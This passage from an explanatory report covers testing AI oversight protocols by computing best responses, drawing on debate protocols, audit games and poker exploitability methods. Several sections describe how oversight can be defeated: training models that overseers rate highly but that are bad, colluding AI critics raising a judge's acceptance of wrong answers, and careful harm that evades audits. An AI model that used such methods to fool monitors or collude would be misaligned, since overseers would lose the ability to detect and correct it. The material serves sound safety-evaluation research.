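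The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same class of problems. The critic may either show that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate, or choose a subclaim to examine. Suppose the debaters agree that a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and the first debater says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the debater has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. A critic who picks a paper at random from the alleged two thirds finds a wrongly counted one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If the debater says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, the critic might have to check all 50, but can win by showing that a single mistake would reverse the result.

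If the critic has at least a one-in-four chance of success at each of a debate's d levels, it reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least (1/4)^d. Repeating the debate raises this probability. Honest play is then a dominant strategy for both debaters, so it works on every question whatever the other debater does. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over questions and lets the estimator's strategy depend on the prover's.

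Both proofs treat human judgement as correct on the smallest claims. They show that debaters can reduce a hard question to these easy claims, but not how often a real judge gets them wrong.

### How the tester can know what the overseer does not

To measure any of these error rates, the tester has to know which outcomes were bad. If the overseer could always tell, there would be no failures to measure, so the tester needs information that the overseer lacks. The overseer has to work under its usual conditions during the test.

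Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, call an oversight process locally adequate for a given model and setting if it can recognise the harmful actions that the model takes there, at least when the model knows they are harmful. To test this, they propose that evaluators train a version of the model to behave in ways that the overseer rates highly but the evaluators know to be bad. Evaluators are then searching for models that make the oversight process fail, rather than for inputs that make a model fail, as in ordinary adversarial testing. They often use a proxy failure that they can verify in place of a bad outcome that they could not.

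The simplest way to get the missing information is to check some answers more thoroughly. If the overseer normally spends five minutes on an answer, the evaluators can pay an expert to spend five hours on a sample. They can also use a proxy failure, a bad outcome chosen because it leaves an obvious trace. The proxy is informative only if the model could cause it in exactly the cases where it could cause the real failure, so it should involve the same difficult step.

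In other cases, the evaluators can find a similar setting in which they know more. To test the oversight of political forecasts, for example, they can use a past situation whose outcome they know and show the overseer only what people knew at the time. To test the oversight of research in a new field, they might substitute an established field and choose overseers who know as little about it as the real overseers would know about the new one.

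Inconsistency tests do not require the correct answers. Evaluators train two copies of a model to give contradictory answers that the overseer rates highly. If the copies disagree on a fraction δ of yes-or-no questions, at least one is wrong each time, so at least one has an error rate of δ/2 or more. Failing to produce such a pair is weaker evidence, because the overseer might reward the same wrong answer from both copies.

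Where the evaluators can score every answer, they can train the opponent on a mixture of two rewards:

$$R = \alpha\,R_{\text{oversight}} - (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{true}}$$

With α = 1, the model only tries to please the overseer. As α falls, it gives up more of the overseer's approval in exchange for worse true performance. The evaluators train models with several values of α and look for the worst one whose ratings still fall within the normal range, which means the overseer cannot reliably rule it out.

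*Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* describes a small experiment of this kind. A language model learned to give clues in a simplified version of the party game Codenames, in which a clue should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. The overseers were short programs with deliberate flaws, such as ignoring two of the four words that the partner had to avoid. A reference overseer without flaws supplied scores for comparison. In the two protocols where a model helped the overseer, these scores were on a different scale from the true result, the number of correct words the partner guessed. The researchers rewarded the clue-giving model for high scores from the flawed overseer and low scores from the reference overseer, but left the reward unchanged when the two agreed. An earlier version without this feature made training worse even when the overseer had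 no flaws, and that damage could have been mistaken for weak oversight.

### Are the interests really opposed?

Real interests are rarely as opposed as they are in a zero-sum game. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater may pursue other aims while still helping the judge reach a correct verdict, in which case the verdict does not capture the whole payoff.

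The zero-sum assumption is cautious for measuring a fixed protocol, because an AI system with different aims cannot do more damage than a best response, provided that the payoff includes everything the overseer cares about. But designing a protocol under this assumption can increase the overseer's losses. Suppose that in the two-channel game the AI system gains from harm on channel A but not on B. An overseer who knows this can inspect A every time and lose nothing. An overseer who uses the zero-sum optimum inspects A only a third of the time and loses 2/3 on average to the same AI system.

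Auditors may have interests of their own too. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a solver that decides whether to behave well and an auditor that decides whether to check. Let g be the solver's gain from misbehaving, and D the difference between its reward for good behaviour and its reward when an audit catches it misbehaving. The auditor receives k for each catch, pays f for flagging good work, and pays m for every audit. At equilibrium, each side makes the other indifferent between its two options, which gives

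$$P(\text{audit}) = \frac{g}{D}, \qquad P(\text{good behaviour}) = \frac{k-m}{k+f}$$

With g = 1, D = 4, k = 5, f = 3 and m = 1, the auditor checks a quarter of the time and the solver behaves well half the time. Doubling the penalty D to 8 halves the audit rate but leaves the solver's behaviour unchanged, because the auditor has less reason to check when the penalty is higher. Agarwal and colleagues note that training may not settle at this equilibrium, and they adjust the rewards as the two models learn.

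Other models have no conflict between the players. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an AI system chooses between "play" (act alone) and "ask", while a human chooses between "trust" and "oversee". The human can change the action only if the AI system asks and the human oversees. In one version, both share a reward that penalizes safety violations, asking and overseeing. More generally, Overman and Bayati prove that extra autonomy which benefits the AI system cannot harm the human, provided that asking is a burden and a single function tracks what each player gains when only that player changes strategy. They are concerned with people who trust a system too much or cannot keep up with it. The model would be a poor test of a hostile system, because an AI system that always plays gets the same result whatever the human does.

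Serious harm can occur even when an AI and its overseer share the same interests. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse. Fetching an item is worth −840 to the team if the shelf is damaged and +430 if it is sound. The operator cannot see the damage and puts its probability at 30%, so fetching the item looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. The operator would therefore let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot fetches the item without asking, and the shelf collapses. If both sides understood a request as a warning, the operator would stop the robot. The harm comes from poor communication, but in a zero-sum model it would be attributed to an adversary.

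### Does the protocol stay fixed, and does the opponent know it?

A best response is calculated against a known strategy, but an AI system may not know a monitor's threshold or an auditor's sampling rates. Kim and colleagues accept that full knowledge is unrealistic but defend assuming it as a conservative design principle. Attackers can often learn part of an auditing policy, such as whose work the auditors tend to recheck, and a policy that still works after a partial leak will probably work under milder conditions.

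*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who know only a set of possible judges and have to learn about the real one from its verdicts. When the debaters know the judge, opposed payoffs always lead to the true answer. When they don't, there are some problems that cooperating debaters can learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes but opposed debaters cannot learn to solve. Judge errors can also multiply the learner's mistakes. For any constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number at least proportional to d × k if the judge errs k times. Knowing the optimal strategies is therefore not enough to predict what debaters will learn in training.

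Overseers also retrain monitors and change their rules. A game can still model these changes, because a strategy can depend on everything a player has observed so far. For example, always doubling the review rate for a type of task after finding harm there can be part of a fixed strategy in a longer game. But if people improvise the changes, an exploitability estimate applies only to the version the tester examined.

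### What if there are several AI systems?

An overseer may supervise many AI systems at once. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models this as a Stackelberg game with one leader and several followers that differ from one another. Finding the leader's best strategy in such games is computationally hard even with two followers.

The problem is more serious if systems that should check each other collude, a possibility Agarwal and colleagues raise for solvers and auditors. The cautious approach is to treat them as a single opponent that controls all their actions. In the debate example above, a critic who wants the wrong answer to win would respond to a faulty calculation by checking the source. The judge would then accept the wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 20% when the critic opposes the speaker. If the critic can stay silent, the judge would accept it 90% of the time,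 the same rate as with no critic.

Merging the systems into one player can overstate the danger, since they may be unable to share what they observe or agree on a plan. Shlegeris and Greenblatt suggested testing the whole arrangement at once by looking for a set of models that all earn good ratings while the oversight misses a proxy failure. They found a counterexample to every formal version of this test they tried, but thought these counterexamples were fairly unrealistic.

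### Do the listed actions cover the real ones?

An opponent in a model can choose only from the actions the modeller has listed. In the audit example, a tester who listed only crude harm would report a detection rate of 90.5%, even though the rate for careful harm is 24%. Leaving out one of the opponent's actions can make a protocol look safer than it is, but cannot make it look more dangerous.

A modeller can reduce this risk by defining the actions broadly. In a debate, the actions can be all texts up to a certain length, including arguments nobody has thought of yet. The search then becomes harder, because no tester can try every text.

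The limits in the model also have to exist in the real protocol. Kenton and colleagues enforced their word limits with instructions and a penalty on the reward, so a debater could still exceed them and receive a lower reward. A tester who assumes a strict limit of 150 words should make sure the deployed protocol cuts off anything longer. Even then, the game covers only what the debaters write to the judge. An AI system that also has access to files or the internet can take actions that are not on any list of arguments.

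## Computing an exact best response

Finding a best response is easier than finding an optimal strategy because one player's strategy is fixed. That player's choices become chance events with known probabilities, like the deal in a card game. The other player, the responder, only has to make the best decisions given those probabilities. If the game is small enough to list in full, a computer can find these decisions exactly in a single pass.

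### A card game with one bet

Suppose two players, a bettor and a caller, play for a pot of 2 chips. The caller always holds the middle of three cards, and the bettor holds the high card or the low card with equal probability. The bettor may bet 1 chip, and the caller can then fold or call by adding 1 chip. If the caller calls or the bettor doesn't bet, the higher card wins the pot.

The bettor follows a fixed strategy of always betting with the high card and bluffing with probability b when holding the low card. The caller knows b but cannot see the card. Taking a fold as zero, the caller loses 1 by calling against the high card and gains 3 (the pot and the bet) by calling a bluff. When the bettor holds the low card and doesn't bet, the caller gains 2.

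The caller has only one decision to make, after a bet, and its information set contains two situations. The bettor has the high card and bets in 1/2 of all hands, and has the low card and bets in b/2 of them. Weighting the payoffs by these probabilities, calling is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-1) + \tfrac{b}{2}(3) = \frac{3b-1}{2}$$

while folding is worth 0. The caller should therefore call if b is above 1/3 and fold if it is below. Hands without a bet add another (1 − b)/2 × 2 = 1 − b either way. Over the whole game, always calling earns (1 + b)/2 and always folding to a bet earns 1 − b.

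| Bluffing probability b | Always call | Always fold to a bet | Best response | Bettor's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | Fold | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Either | 0 |
| 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/3 | Call | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Call | 1/3 |

The bettor minimizes the caller's best result by bluffing a third of the time, which gives the caller a game value of 2/3. If the bettor bluffs two thirds of the time, a caller who always calls gets 5/6, so the exploitability of that strategy is 5/6 − 2/3 = 1/6. Never bluffing is twice as exploitable, at 1/3, because the caller can then safely fold to every bet.

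The calculation has to add up each action's value across all the situations in an information set before picking an action. If it picked the best action in each situation separately, it would fold against the high card and call against the low one, earning (2 + b)/2. At b = 2/3 that is 4/3, far more than any caller could earn without seeing the bettor's card.

### Backward induction over information sets

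In longer games, the value of an early action depends on what the responder will do later. The algorithm therefore starts with the last decisions and works back to the first, a method called backward induction.

Let r(h) be the probability that chance and the fixed player lead to situation h if the responder plays towards it. This weight can omit the responder's own earlier choices. A player who remembers everything made the same choices on the way to every situation in an information set, so including them would scale all the weights in that set equally and would not change the best action.

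For each action a at an information set I, the algorithm adds up two amounts. One is the responder's weighted payoff u at the endings Z(I, a), which the game can reach without another decision by the responder. The other is the value of the information sets N(I, a) where the responder may have to decide next. The value of I is the larger total among its actions:

$$V(I) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_{z \in Z(I,a)} r(z)\,u(z) + \sum_{I' \in N(I,a)} V(I') \Big]$$

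Suppose the caller in the card game could also sell the hand for 0.7 before the bettor acts. The algorithm first works out the later decision, then compares the value of playing on with 0.7. The caller should keep the hand at b = 2/3, where playing on is worth 5/6, and sell it at b = 1/3, where playing on is worth 2/3.

The computer can calculate the weights on the way forward through the game and the choices on the way back, so it needs to visit each situation only once. Repeating this for the other player gives both best-response values. Each value is the responder's own payoff, so in a zero-sum game NashConv is the sum of the two values.

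### Limit hold'em

Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states, so visiting each one just once would take about ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson and colleagues cut this to about a day by reorganising the calculation in four ways.

Johanson and colleagues first grouped the states that look the same to an onlooker who sees the bets and the public cards but no private cards. Within a group, a player may hold any of up to 1,326 hands. The ordinary algorithm handles each of the responder's hands separately and looks up the fixed player's strategy every time. But the fixed player cannot see the responder's hand, so its probabilities are the same in every case and one lookup is enough. They estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

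They also found a faster way to compute the payoffs when the players show their cards. With five public cards, each player can have any of 1,081 hands, and comparing every pair takes more than a million steps. If the computer first sorts the hands by strength, it can move up the list while keeping running totals of how likely the fixed player is to hold a weaker or a stronger hand. It then corrects the totals for hands that contain one of the responder's cards, since two players cannot hold the same card. This version ran 7.7 times faster and gave exactly the same values.

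Treating deals that differ only in suit as the same deal made the tree of public states 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the strategy under test also plays those deals the same way. The remaining work was split into 24,570 independent pieces of about 4.5 minutes each, which took 76 days of computing on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

The results are exact apart from rounding. All seven competition programs were less exploitable than a player who folds every hand, who is exploitable for 750 mBB/h. Always calling is exploitable for 1,163 mBB/h, and always raising for 3,698 mBB/h.

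With an exact measure, Johanson and colleagues could also check whether grouping hands more finely in the simplified game made the resulting strategy less exploitable in the full game. Earlier work on a toy game had found cases where finer grouping made the strategy much more exploitable. In limit hold'em, finer grouping reduced exploitability with all four grouping methods they tried.

Solving the simplified game more precisely, however, could make a strategy worse in the full game. As the solving algorithm ran, exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly, even though it kept falling in the simplified game. Johanson and colleagues call this a form of overfitting. They also found that solving a slightly wrong game, with 7% added to the winner's payoff, lowered a strategy's exploitability in the real game from 267 to 261 mBB/h, perhaps because the change hid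 some of the errors that grouping had introduced. Tuning an oversight protocol in a simplified model carries the same risk, since an improvement in the model may make the real protocol worse. Poker researchers can check for this by computing a best response in the full game, as *Abstraction Agent* (2026) does for its own grouping of hands.

### Five games with millions of information sets

For many years, researchers who trained neural networks to play games mostly measured exploitability in very small games, such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets, and relied on matches in larger ones. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released software that computes exact exploitability for five games of intermediate size.

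One of the five games is liar's dice, a bluffing game, with two five-sided dice for each player. The other four are the classical and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and of Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board. All four use a three-by-three board, and players cannot see each other's moves. A player who tries to move to an occupied cell must choose another cell in the classical versions but loses the turn in the abrupt versions.

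| Game | Game states | Information sets | Time to compute a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 11 seconds |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 27 seconds |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 27 seconds |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 47 seconds |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 47 seconds |

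The standard routine in the OpenSpiel library ran out of memory on all five, on a machine with 256 gigabytes. The new software, called exp-a-spiel, needs less than two minutes on ordinary hardware for a full exploitability calculation. It avoids storing the game tree by using what game theorists call the sequence form. A strategy becomes a list of numbers, one for each sequence of actions the player could take, giving the probability that the player's own choices follow that sequence. If x and y are the two players' lists, the first player's average payoff is

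$$u(x,y) = x^{\top} A\, y$$

where the matrix A holds the payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of chance events. To find a best response to y, the software computes the vector Ay, which gives the contribution of each of the first player's sequences against that fixed strategy. It then chooses the best action at each information set, from the last to the first. This is the same backward induction as before, but the representation is about a thousand times smaller than the game tree. The software does not store A either, and works out its entries as it needs them.

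Rudolph and colleagues used it to compare seven learning algorithms. Four were designed with games of hidden information in mind:

- NFSP trains a player against the average of its opponent's past play.
- PSRO builds up a collection of strategies by repeatedly adding a trained response to a mixture of the existing ones.
- ESCHER is a neural-network version of counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for solving games small enough to store in a table.
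- R-NaD penalises a player for moving too far from a reference strategy, which it updates from time to time.

The other three (PPO, PPG and MMD) are policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Many researchers believed that general-purpose policy-gradient methods such as PPO were unsuited to games with hidden information, because two players who keep adapting to each other can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

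For every combination of algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three training runs each. They then trained the best five settings ten more times from fresh random starts. In total, they did 7,000 runs, using more than 345,000 hours of processor time. None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the policy-gradient methods. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO was uncompetitive in most. Matches between the trained players gave a similar ranking.

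One probable reason for PPO's poor reputation is that the default weight on its reward for keeping a player's choices random is too low. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in widely used software libraries ranged from 0 to 0.01. Researchers who used PPO as a baseline with these defaults would have trained players that randomised too little.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not conclusive, since four of their five games are much alike, they tested only one algorithm from each specialised family, and other settings or longer training might have changed the order. Naboulsi (2026), in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, found the same pattern among learning algorithms in simulated takeover auctions, but exact solvers did better still wherever the game fitted in a table. In one auction, counterfactual regret minimisation reached an exploitability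 of 0.0037 in 69 seconds, while PPO reached 0.016 in about 300 seconds.

The shared benchmark also makes modest improvements visible. Fan and Farina (2026) changed how a policy-gradient method estimates the value of an action in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Their change lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned baselines on three of the five games. For no-limit hold'em and the card game Dou Dizhu, which has at least 10⁵³ information sets, they had to use matches against other programs instead.

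### What exact computation requires

The algorithm needs a finite list of actions at every decision, the probability of each chance event, a payoff at every ending, and a fixed strategy that the tester can query in every hidden situation. All of this has to be small enough to go through in full.

A neural network can meet these requirements if the game is small. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) replays the observations that lead to each information set, records the network's action probabilities there, and runs backward induction on the resulting table. For larger games, it trains an opponent instead. *NashPG* (2025) does the same for three of its seven test games.

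For a protocol built from language models, the greatest obstacle is the number of possible actions. The shortest critiques in the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues were limited to 50 words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰ different texts of that length, compared with about 10¹⁶² information sets in no-limit hold'em. Most of these texts are nonsense, but even ten sensible choices for each word would leave 10⁵⁰. If a debater writes only one message to a frozen judge, the best response is the text that the judge is most likely to accept, but there are too many texts to check them all.

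Poker researchers reduced their work by using known regularities, such as that only the relative strength of two hands decides who wins at the end. No known ordering of arguments would similarly let a tester skip most of them. A small change in wording may change a judge's verdict, so testing one argument does not show how the judge would respond to similar ones.

Querying the strategy is easier when the judge is a language model. A tester can run the model on any text, as often as necessary and from the same starting point. If the model's output probabilities are available, the tester can read the probability of each verdict directly. Otherwise the tester has to estimate it from repeated votes, and with eight votes the standard error can be as large as 18 percentage points. Human judges are harder to query because they get tired and remember arguments they have already seen. If the overseer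 also writes questions or instructions, the calculation needs the probability of every text it might write.

Chance events are harder to specify in AI oversight than in poker, where everyone knows the deck. An overseer of coding agents has no complete list of the tasks users will submit next month, let alone their probabilities. A tester can use a sample of past tasks, but the computed best response is then exact only for that sample.

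In a mathematics debate with a known answer, a program can compute the payoffs by checking whether the judge accepted a wrong answer, whatever the debaters wrote. For a research proposal, an expert might have to assess each possible ending separately. Using a proxy failure that a program can recognise supplies the missing payoffs, but the result is then a best response under the proxy's payoffs and may not be one in the original game.

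Parts of a protocol may still be small enough for an exact calculation. In the earlier example of a monitor with a limited audit budget, the AI system had two ways of doing harm, which the overseer caught 90.5% and 24% of the time. Comparing the two rates gives the exact best response. But in a real deployment, the tester would have to estimate these rates from experiments.

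## Approximating a best response by short search

Testers can approximate a best response by searching a few actions ahead against the fixed strategy and estimating how good each resulting position is. Chess programs use a similar search because they cannot follow every line of play to the end. If the testers' estimates are poor, or their search leaves out the best action, the response they find can fall far short of a true best response.

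### How local best response works

Lisý and Bowling designed local best response (LBR) for no-limit hold'em. LBR looks one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets or folds afterwards. It plays hands against the program under test, choosing each action as the situation arises rather than preparing a complete strategy in advance. To do this, it needs the program's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with every hand the program might hold.

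LBR keeps a list of those hands and their probabilities, which poker players call the opponent's range. At the start, the 50 cards that LBR cannot see form 1,225 possible pairs, all equally likely. When the program takes an action a, LBR updates the probability π(h) of each hand h by Bayes' rule:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(h) = \frac{\pi(h)\,\sigma(a \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} \pi(h')\,\sigma(a \mid h')}$$

Here σ(a | h) is the probability that the program takes action a with hand h. If the program raises three times as often with a pair of aces as with a pair of sixes, a raise triples the odds of aces relative to sixes. The calculation is exact because LBR has access to the program's strategy and does not group similar hands.

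LBR then works out w, its chance of winning if neither player bets again. It goes through every way of dealing the remaining public cards and compares its own hand with each hand in the range. Let P be the chips in the pot and c the amount LBR must add to call. Folding counts as zero, so calling is worth

$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c$$

A bet also gives the program a chance to fold. Suppose LBR raises by a chips on top of the c it needs to call. It adds up the program's folding probability over the whole range to get f. It then reduces the probability of each hand by how often the program would fold it, and recalculates its chance of winning, w_a, against the range that remains. The bet is worth

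$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[\,w_a(P+a) - (1-w_a)(c+a)\,\big]$$

If the program folds, LBR wins the pot. If the program calls, LBR either wins the pot plus the program's extra a chips or loses the c + a chips it just put in. LBR repeats this calculation for each bet on the tester's list. It takes the action with the highest value, and folds if none is worth more than zero.

For example, suppose all the public cards are on the table and the pot holds 100 chips. The program has a strong hand with probability 40%, a middling hand with probability 40% and a weak hand with probability 20%. It now declines to bet, which it does half the time with a strong hand and always with a middling or weak one. The updated probabilities are 25% for a strong hand, 50% for a middling hand and 25% for a weak hand.

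LBR's hand beats only the weak hands, so also declining to bet is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 chips. If LBR bets 100, the program always folds a weak hand, folds a middling hand 80% of the time and never folds a strong one. The program therefore folds with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, and LBR loses whenever the program calls. The bet is worth 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 100 = 30 chips, so LBR bluffs.

### Why the winnings are a lower bound

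LBR chooses its actions using only its own cards, the public cards, the betting and the program's known strategy, so it is a legal strategy. A best response earns at least as much on average as any legal strategy, so LBR cannot earn more on average than a best response.

This argument holds even if the values U(call) and U(a) are badly wrong, because they only guide LBR's choices and the tester reports what LBR actually wins. Since the game value over a pair of hands is zero, those winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. The only complication is that the average over a limited number of hands can exceed the expected winnings by luck.

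LBR needs little enough computation to be used on large programs, although it has to query the strategy for every possible hand after each bet it considers. On Lisý and Bowling's cluster, a batch of 1,000 hands took up to half an hour when LBR could only fold or call, and generally up to eight hours when it could choose among 56 bet sizes.

### Results against competition programs

Lisý and Bowling tested the 2013 and 2014 versions of Hyperborean, along with Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 competition. The winner's developers could not take part in time. Judging by their matches, that year's top three programs were almost equally good, with less than 24 mBB/h between any two.

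The table shows LBR's average winnings in mBB/h. The last column is for Full Cards, a research program that played with smaller stacks of 100 big blinds. In the rows marked "last two", LBR had to check (decline to bet) or call in the first two rounds. The 95% confidence intervals are ±152 or narrower.

| Actions LBR considered | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
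|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | All | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

With 97.5% confidence, each of the four competition programs was exploitable for more than 3,180 mBB/h, over four times the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand. Even when it only folded and called, LBR won between 407 and 1,048 mBB/h, whereas a professional hopes to win 50.

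LBR won less from Act1 than from Slumbot, although Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition. Act1 may still be the more exploitable of the two, since both figures are only lower bounds and LBR may have missed more of Act1's weaknesses than of Slumbot's.

Limiting LBR's bets also helped locate the programs' errors. Hyperborean had been prepared for only a few bet sizes, and Lisý and Bowling ran LBR with exactly those sizes in the last two rounds. LBR still won 4,743 mBB/h from the 2013 version and 4,789 mBB/h from the 2014 version. Neither version faced an unfamiliar bet in this test, so the losses came mainly from grouping different hands together.

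### Betting too early

Against the 2013 version of Hyperborean, LBR won 619 mBB/h when it could use all 56 bet sizes throughout the hand, but 5,062 mBB/h when it had to wait until the last two rounds to use them. LBR gained from this restriction because it is short-sighted. The restriction only removes strategies, so a true best response could never gain from it.

A simpler opponent shows how this happens. Suppose a player calls every bet, and both players have 200 big blinds. The best response is to wait until all the public cards are out and then go all-in with any hand that is more likely than not to win. Half of all hands qualify, and the all-in bet wins three quarters of the time, for an average gain of 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand.

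LBR goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning passes 50%, even if later cards may turn a good hand into a bad one. Against this player, it won only 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet in every round, 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds, and the full 50 in expectation when it could bet only in the last. LBR's formula compares betting now with never betting, so it leaves out the value of betting later with more information.

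Early bets have another drawback against a program that sometimes folds. A large bet in the first round may make the program fold, so LBR wins only a small pot. If LBR had just called, the pot might have grown and the program might have lost much more through a later mistake.

For the same reason, a longer list of actions can make LBR do worse. Against Slumbot, LBR won 4,020 mBB/h in the last two rounds with only pot-sized and all-in bets, but 3,763 with 56 bet sizes. As Moravčík and colleagues explain, an extra option may look good locally but lead LBR away from a larger flaw. A tester should therefore try several lists and waiting rules. Each run gives a valid lower bound, and the highest is the most informative.

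### Bet sizes the program did not expect

Full Cards does not group hands. Moravčík and colleagues report that its strategy took about 14 processor-years to compute and fills almost two terabytes. To make the computation possible, its developers prepared it for only two bet sizes, a pot-sized bet and all-in.

When LBR used the same two bet sizes in the last two rounds, it lost 536 mBB/h, whereas an exact best response restricted to those sizes would have won 90. So LBR's list contained profitable replies, but LBR missed them because it does not look far enough ahead. Calling every early bet with every hand may have added to the loss, since this is expensive unless the opponent makes large mistakes later. LBR also overvalues calling because it assumes it will not have to pay any more to see who wins.

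Once LBR could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mBB/h. It looked no further ahead than before, so the difference came from the list of actions. When Full Cards faced a bet size it had no strategy for, it had to treat the bet as one of the sizes it was built to handle. Suppose it treats a bet of twice the pot as a pot-sized bet. Calling a pot-sized bet breaks even with about a 33% chance of winning, but calling the larger bet requires a 40% chance. The program will therefore call with hands that win 35% of the time, and those calls lose money on average.

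Choosing at random between nearby known sizes reduced the loss to 1,981 mBB/h. LBR still won 1,849 mBB/h using only five of the 56 sizes: the minimum bet, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in.

The exact figure of 90 mBB/h was correct for the smaller game, but it did not show how badly Full Cards would do against other bets. A better search would not have corrected this, because the actions that hurt Full Cards were not among those the search could consider.

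### DeepStack

DeepStack avoids both weaknesses. It does not group hands when it chooses an action, and it recalculates its strategy from the actual bets at every decision, so it does not have to treat one bet size as another. It looks a few actions ahead and uses neural networks to estimate what each hand is worth after that.

Moravčík and colleagues ran LBR against it in four settings, and LBR lost in all of them:

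| LBR's options | LBR's result (mBB/h) |
|---|---|
| Fold and call only | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bet sizes in the second round only | −602 ± 214 |

The last setting targets the round in which DeepStack depends most on its networks. Changing the bet sizes that DeepStack itself considered made little difference, and LBR still lost at least about 400 mBB/h.

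These results are good evidence that DeepStack does not have the large, easily found flaws of Slumbot, Act1 and the 2014 version of Hyperborean, each of which lost to LBR in all four settings. They do not establish how exploitable DeepStack is, because a negative lower bound gives no information. LBR also lost to Full Cards with pot-sized and all-in bets, although an exact response could have won. Moravčík and colleagues concluded only that DeepStack either is much less exploitable or has weaknesses that take a more sophisticated search to find.

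Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020), in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, rebuilt DeepStack from its published description, with some changes. LBR, limited to folding and calling, lost 536 mBB/h to the new version, slightly more than it lost to the original. But the new version lost 63 mBB/h to Slumbot over 150,000 hands. Any opponent's expected winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, so this match was more informative than LBR, even though Slumbot was not designed to exploit its opponent. The evidence is weak, however, because the standard error was 40 mBB/h, so the loss could be due to luck.

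Zarick and colleagues also built a stronger program, Supremus, which beat Slumbot by 176 mBB/h. LBR lost 951 mBB/h to Supremus, which they took as a sign that Supremus was less exploitable than DeepStack. That may well be true, but LBR's result does not show it, because once LBR is losing, a larger loss may only mean that its style of play is even less suited to the new opponent.

Researchers still use LBR as a quick check. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, used it, along with matches against Slumbot, to track a poker program over four days of training. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) adapts it to a program for competitive Pokémon battles. At each decision, the test opponent receives the program's action probabilities and picks the best reply according to payoff tables the program itself has calculated.

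This reply gained an average of 0.117 per decision, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the program always chose its most probable action, but only 0.0004 when it chose actions at random according to their probabilities. The second figure shows that the program randomises well within its model of the game. The figure cannot reveal errors in that model, such as good actions left out of the search or later positions that the network evaluates incorrectly.

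### Assuming perfect play beyond the search

LBR's assumption that nobody will bet again is only a rough guess. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) introduces continual depth-limited best response (CDBR), which instead assumes that both players will play optimally once the search ends. Within the search, the opponent keeps its known strategy and the responder looks for the best reply. After each step, the responder searches again from the new situation.

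If the estimates of optimal play are exact, CDBR always earns at least the game value on average. The real opponent cannot do better than the optimal opponent assumed in the estimates, so the responder earns at least what the search predicts. That prediction is at least the game value, because the responder could have played an equilibrium strategy. LBR has no such guarantee. In Leduc poker, against strategies that a solving algorithm had improved for 34 rounds or more, LBR stopped winning and then lost by growing amounts, while CDBR never fell below the game value.

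Looking further ahead usually helps. Against a random player in Leduc poker, CDBR achieved 74.4% of a true best response's gain when it looked one action ahead and 97.1% when it looked five ahead. But a deeper search can also do worse. It may find a small early mistake by the opponent and choose actions that exploit it, when a shallower search would have missed that mistake and happened to reach a part of the game where the opponent makes a much larger one.

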